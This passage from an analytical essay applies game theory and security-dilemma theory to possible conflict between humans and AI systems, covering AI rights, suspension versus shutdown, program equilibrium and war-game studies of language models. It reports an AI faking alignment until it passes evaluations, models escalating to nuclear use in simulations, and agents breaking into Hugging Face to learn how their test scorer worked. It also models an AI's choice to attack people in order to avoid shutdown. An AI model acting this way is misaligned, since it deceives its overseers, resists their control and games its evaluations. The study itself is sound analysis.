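Suppose trade is worth 300 a year to each side, and each values next year's benefits at 90 percent of this year's. Trade is then worth 3,000 in total, which raises the value of peace from 3,000 to 6,000. Peace is now better than a successful attack, but an attack is still the best reply to an attack. Trade has turned the Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt, in which each side should keep the peace if it is at least 50 percent confident that the other will. Salib and Goldstein make the stronger claim that cooperation becomes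 the dominant strategy. In this example, that would also require that a side attacked while at peace do no worse than one that fought back.

### Replies to the proposal

Trade keeps the peace only while each side needs the other. In the example, attacking becomes the better choice again unless trade is worth more than 2,000. Salib and Goldstein expect people to have something to sell for a long time, even to an AI that does everything better than they do. If an AI can do either ten units of research or one safety inspection in an hour, it gives up ten units of research for each inspection it does, so it gains by giving a person anything less to do the inspection. This shows that trade is better than no trade, but not that it is better than conquest. People occupy land and use electricity that an AI could put to other purposes, and it may gain more by taking those than by trading for inspections.

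If people foresee that the AI will need them less each year, they face the same problem as Fearon's declining state. The AI's promise to keep trading would not reassure them, and they might prefer to shut the AI down while they still can.

Others object that rights would make it harder to switch off a dangerous system. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (Alexander and Simon, 2026) names Yoshua Bengio, Yuval Harari, Mustafa Suleyman and Max Tegmark among those who have raised this concern. Alexander and Simon argue in reply that a government could pause a system and store its full state without destroying it. American law already allows quarantine, involuntary commitment and detention before trial, all of which restrict people who have a right to life. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) compares such a pause to a carmaker's recall of a defective model, and notes that a recall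 of systems with fundamental rights would have to respect those rights.

Alexander and Simon also doubt that economic rights are enough. A government can dissolve a corporation, so an AI with only a corporation's rights could still cease to exist. They suggest that an AI whose survival is at stake may need the stronger rights of a natural person, though they don't propose these rights for current systems or favor building systems that would qualify.

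Suspension can be added to the same example. Suppose the AI values being paused and later restarted at 1,500, where deletion was worth 0.

| What changes | Peace | AI alone attacks | Both attack | Humans alone attack | AI's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 | 0 | Attack |
| Trade | 6,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 | 0 | Keep the peace if at least 50% confident that humans will |
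| Suspension replaces deletion | 3,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 | 1,500 | Attack if more than 20% confident that humans will not |
| Both | 6,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 | 1,500 | Keep the peace |

With both changes, keeping the peace is the AI's best choice whatever it expects people to do. With suspension alone, the AI is in a game of Chicken, where it gives way to firm opponents and exploits hesitant ones. The result in the last row holds only if the AI believes that people will restart it. A suspended system can't complain or go to court, so it depends on somebody else to enforce the promise to restart it. Alexander and Simon propose periodic or continual safety reviews, and an AI would have to judge whether the reviewers were likely to be fair.

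### Which assumptions carry over from states to AI

Unlike a state, an AI system can run as many copies of itself as it has computers for. Salib and Goldstein argue that copies with identical goals that can coordinate would behave as a single actor, so they need not fear one another. Hidden copies also make the system harder to destroy. Jervis argued that a state that can survive being exploited can safely wait, and Bostrom noted that a program that can make exact duplicates of itself has less reason to protect any one of them. An AI with secure backups may therefore have less reason to strike first, but people have more reason to, because they can't be sure that shutting down the copies they know about would stop it.

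Copying also makes strength change quickly. A navy takes years to build, but a system that gains access to ten times as many computers may have ten times as many workers by the next day. In Powell's model, states keep the peace by holding enough arms to survive a sudden build-up, and they need more arms when the possible build-up is larger.

When AI systems act in seconds, people have less time to find out whether a hostile-looking act was a mistake. But speed can also help cooperation. Two programs that exchange data a thousand times an hour can make each exchange so small that a single betrayal does little harm, and each can stop as soon as the other cheats.

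**Vulnerability.** Most AI systems run on computers that someone else owns, and the owner can switch the systems off. By Jervis's reasoning, such a system has an unusually strong fear of being exploited if it values its future at all. A developer can reduce that fear at little expense, for example by promising to store old versions instead of deleting them. People would be vulnerable to a system that had escaped their control, and they can't be restored from a stored copy.

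Developers can run an AI system thousands of times and read its written reasoning to look for its aims, which no government can do with a foreign leader. But a system that recognizes a test can hide its aims. Salib and Goldstein cite an experiment in which Anthropic deliberately produced a misaligned version of its model Claude, which wrote that it should "pretend to be aligned" until it had passed its evaluations. The experiment shows that a system can behave this way, but not that systems commonly develop such aims on their own.

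Two AI systems may also start with different priors, meaning the probabilities they hold before seeing any evidence. *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment* points out that people who deploy AI agents can't expect the agents' priors to match. Suppose two systems see the same rival arm, and both know that greedy rivals always arm and peaceful ones do so a quarter of the time. If the first system initially put the chance that the rival was greedy at 20 percent, it now puts it at 50 percent. If the second started at 5 percent, it is now at about 17 percent. Neither has made a mistake, but if both use 50 percent as the threshold for arming, only the first has reached it.

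### Agreements between programs that can read each other

Programs may be able to make promises in a way that states cannot. In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program that can read the other's program before choosing a move. One such program cooperates if the other's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit it in a Prisoner's Dilemma, both cooperate, and neither can gain by submitting a different program, because the other's program would then defect.

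Programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves will fail to cooperate if one text has an extra space. Caspar Oesterheld's *Robust Program Equilibrium* (2019) describes a program that doesn't need matching text. With a small probability, say 5 percent, it cooperates at once. Otherwise it simulates how the other program would play against it and copies that move. When two of these programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on, until one simulated program cooperates at once. The programs above it in the chain then copy its move and cooperate. With Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, a program that always defects against Oesterheld's program gets 4 in 5 percent of games and 2 in the rest, an average of 2.1, while a program that cooperates gets 3.

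An agreement of this kind addresses both doubt and the commitment problem, since each side can see what the other's program will do and the program can't depart from its code. It works only if the program each side reads is the one that runs, and nobody replaces it afterwards. To guarantee this, two states would need trusted hardware that their inspectors could check.

Modern AI systems are also much harder to read than the programs in these proofs. A large model consists of billions of numbers, and nobody can yet predict its behavior in every situation by examining them. A rival with a copy of the model could test it, but could also search it for weaknesses. Coe and Vaynman found the same trade-off in arms inspections. A neutral computer might run both systems and report only whether each would keep the agreement, but both sides would have to trust its operator.

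In a dispute between humans and an AI, inspecting the AI's code could at best prove its intentions to the humans, who have no code to show in return. Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model implies that this one-sided proof is not enough, because an AI known to be peaceful would still have reason to defend itself against people it didn't trust.

### Simulated civilizations and unseen witnesses

*Higher-Order Reasoning under Intent Uncertainty Reinforces the Hobbesian Trap* (Kuusela and Roy, 2024) simulates two rational civilizations in space that can't communicate, to see when they strike first. Each has a level of technology that grows over time, and at each step one of them may attack, hide or do nothing. An attack destroys the target if the target is weaker and within reach. A civilization loses 1 unit of utility if it is destroyed. A "selfish" civilization loses nothing by attacking, while a "weakly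 universalist" one, which would rather not destroy others, loses 0.1.

The civilizations also differ in how many levels deep they reason. A first-level civilization assumes that the other acts at random. A second-level one assumes that the other is a first-level reasoner, and so considers the other's beliefs. The important test involves a strong civilization that a weaker one may soon overtake.

Selfish civilizations at both levels always attacked when they expected to be overtaken. Weakly universalist civilizations at the first level attacked more often the surer they were of being overtaken, because an opponent that acts at random might attack once it was stronger. Those at the second level never attacked, because they understood that an opponent with mild scruples would gain nothing by attacking a civilization it had already surpassed.

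Kuusela and Roy then made each civilization think there was a 50 percent chance that the other was selfish. Second-level reasoners began to attack again, in 14 to 23 percent of runs when they thought they would very likely be overtaken. The margin of error was almost 25 percentage points, but attacks appeared in all four settings where overtaking was most likely. The weaker civilization, which had almost never hidden, now hid 30 to 50 percent of the time. In these results, deeper reasoning removed the attacks when aims were known, and doubt about aims brought them back, although the paper's title suggests that deeper reasoning makes the trap worse. Baliga and Sjöström's chain of fear, by contrast, requires both long reasoning and doubt.

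The simulation has only two players, and both know it. Dam (2026) asks in *First Attack, Final Offensive* what changes if a civilization can never be sure that it has found everyone nearby. The question comes from the "Dark Forest" argument, named after a novel by Liu Cixin, that a civilization should strike any other it detects. The question also applies to AI agents on open networks, where a third agent may be watching.

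Dam's paper contains proofs rather than an experiment. In one example, an agent faces a neighbor that it knows will keep attacking. Over three steps, the agent expects to survive 2.63 steps if it strikes and 1.91 if it does nothing, a gain of 0.72 from striking. But an unseen agent might punish the strike, or help an agent that had held back, which could turn the gain into a loss of up to 0.9. Striking is certain to be better, whatever else the agent believes, only if the agent thinks the chance of an unseen agent acting is 44.5 percent or less. Over two hundred later steps, the limit falls to 3.9 percent.

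Dam proves that the limit is below one half for every course of action, including cooperation, unless the agent knows that all the alternatives would destroy it. If the agent can assume that no stranger will help it, the limit for cooperating with a reliable partner can be much higher (85 percent in one example), while the limit for striking stays below one half. The paper does not recommend a course of action. Its proofs show that some belief about unseen agents would favor restraint, but not that a sensible agent would hold that belief.

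### Language models as strategists

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested five language models, now long out of date, in simulated games. In each game, one model governed all eight imaginary nations for two simulated weeks. The games began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no crisis. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and the nations tended to build up arms against one another. In rare cases, a model launched nuclear weapons.

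In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) used newer models and a more detailed game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of nuclear-armed states in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Their options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a choice with a more violent one, and only the side that had made the choice knew it was an accident.

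| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |
| Games won without a deadline | 100% | 25% | 0% |
| Games won with a deadline | 33% | 38% | 75% |

GPT-5.2 ended up in all-out war twice, both times because the simulation escalated a less extreme choice, while Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once. No model chose any of the eight options that were concessions of some kind. After a nuclear threat or strike, the other side reduced its level of violence only a quarter of the time.

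In one game, Claude described the security dilemma, writing that "rational defensive actions appear as aggressive preparations to the other side", and chose to de-escalate. In another game, it recognized a dangerous spiral but escalated sharply anyway, reasoning that backing down would encourage its rivals.

The game's design gave the models plenty of reason to fight. The two states competed for territory, and every game ended with a winner, so this was not a contest between security seekers. Payne also gave each leader a personality, which the models may have been acting out. The three models played very differently, and GPT-5.2 changed its style almost completely when the game had a deadline. Two games ended in nuclear strikes on the final turn, when no later turns remained to give the states a reason for restraint.

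*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 short scenarios that another AI model had written from a public database of AI risks. In one, a defense minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment while a rival decides the same thing. Each scenario has the structure of a standard game. Two people who classified a sample of 30 scenarios agreed with each other on 26. On average, the models chose the action that led to the best total result 61 percent of the time.

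| Model | Cooperates in Prisoner's Dilemmas | Cooperates in Stag Hunts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 98% | 70% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 31% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 85% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 20% |
| Average of all 15 | 47% | 57% |

Cobben and colleagues count defection in a Prisoner's Dilemma as a failure, which makes sense if the aim is the common good. But an actor that plays once and cares only about its own payoff would never cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma, so it would cooperate at least as often in Stag Hunts. Gemini 3 Flash roughly fits this pattern. Five of the 15 models, including Claude 4.5 Opus and GPT-5.2, cooperated more often in Prisoner's Dilemmas than in Stag Hunts, so they were not maximizing the payoffs in the scenarios. They may care about the other side's result, or they may be repeating what people tend to write about such situations.

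The Stag Hunt results are closer to the security dilemma. With payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, a model that expected its partner to cooperate 57 percent of the time should cooperate, but it should defect if being exploited were worth −5 instead of 1. Changes to the game raised the rate of good outcomes by up to 31 percent, and mediation worked best. A check for whether models knew they were being tested found signs of it in only 0.34 percent of cases, but it relied on another AI model reading their written reasoning, so it would miss awareness that never appeared there.

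These experiments show how language models respond when given the role of strategist, which governments that consult such models need to know. The experiments are weaker evidence about rational actors, because a model trained on thousands of accounts of crises can write what a fearful leader would write without having anything to fear. The models also had nothing to lose outside the game.

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is better evidence than a simulation of what AI agents do when they want something, because it had real consequences. METR's investigators found that the agents seemed to attack mainly to learn how the program that scored their test worked. On this account, they were seeking knowledge that would help them do well on the test, not defending themselves against Hugging Face or one another, so their motive fits Omohundro's argument about useful resources better than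 Jervis's about fear. Assuring the agents that nobody meant them harm would not have stopped them, though stronger security might have.
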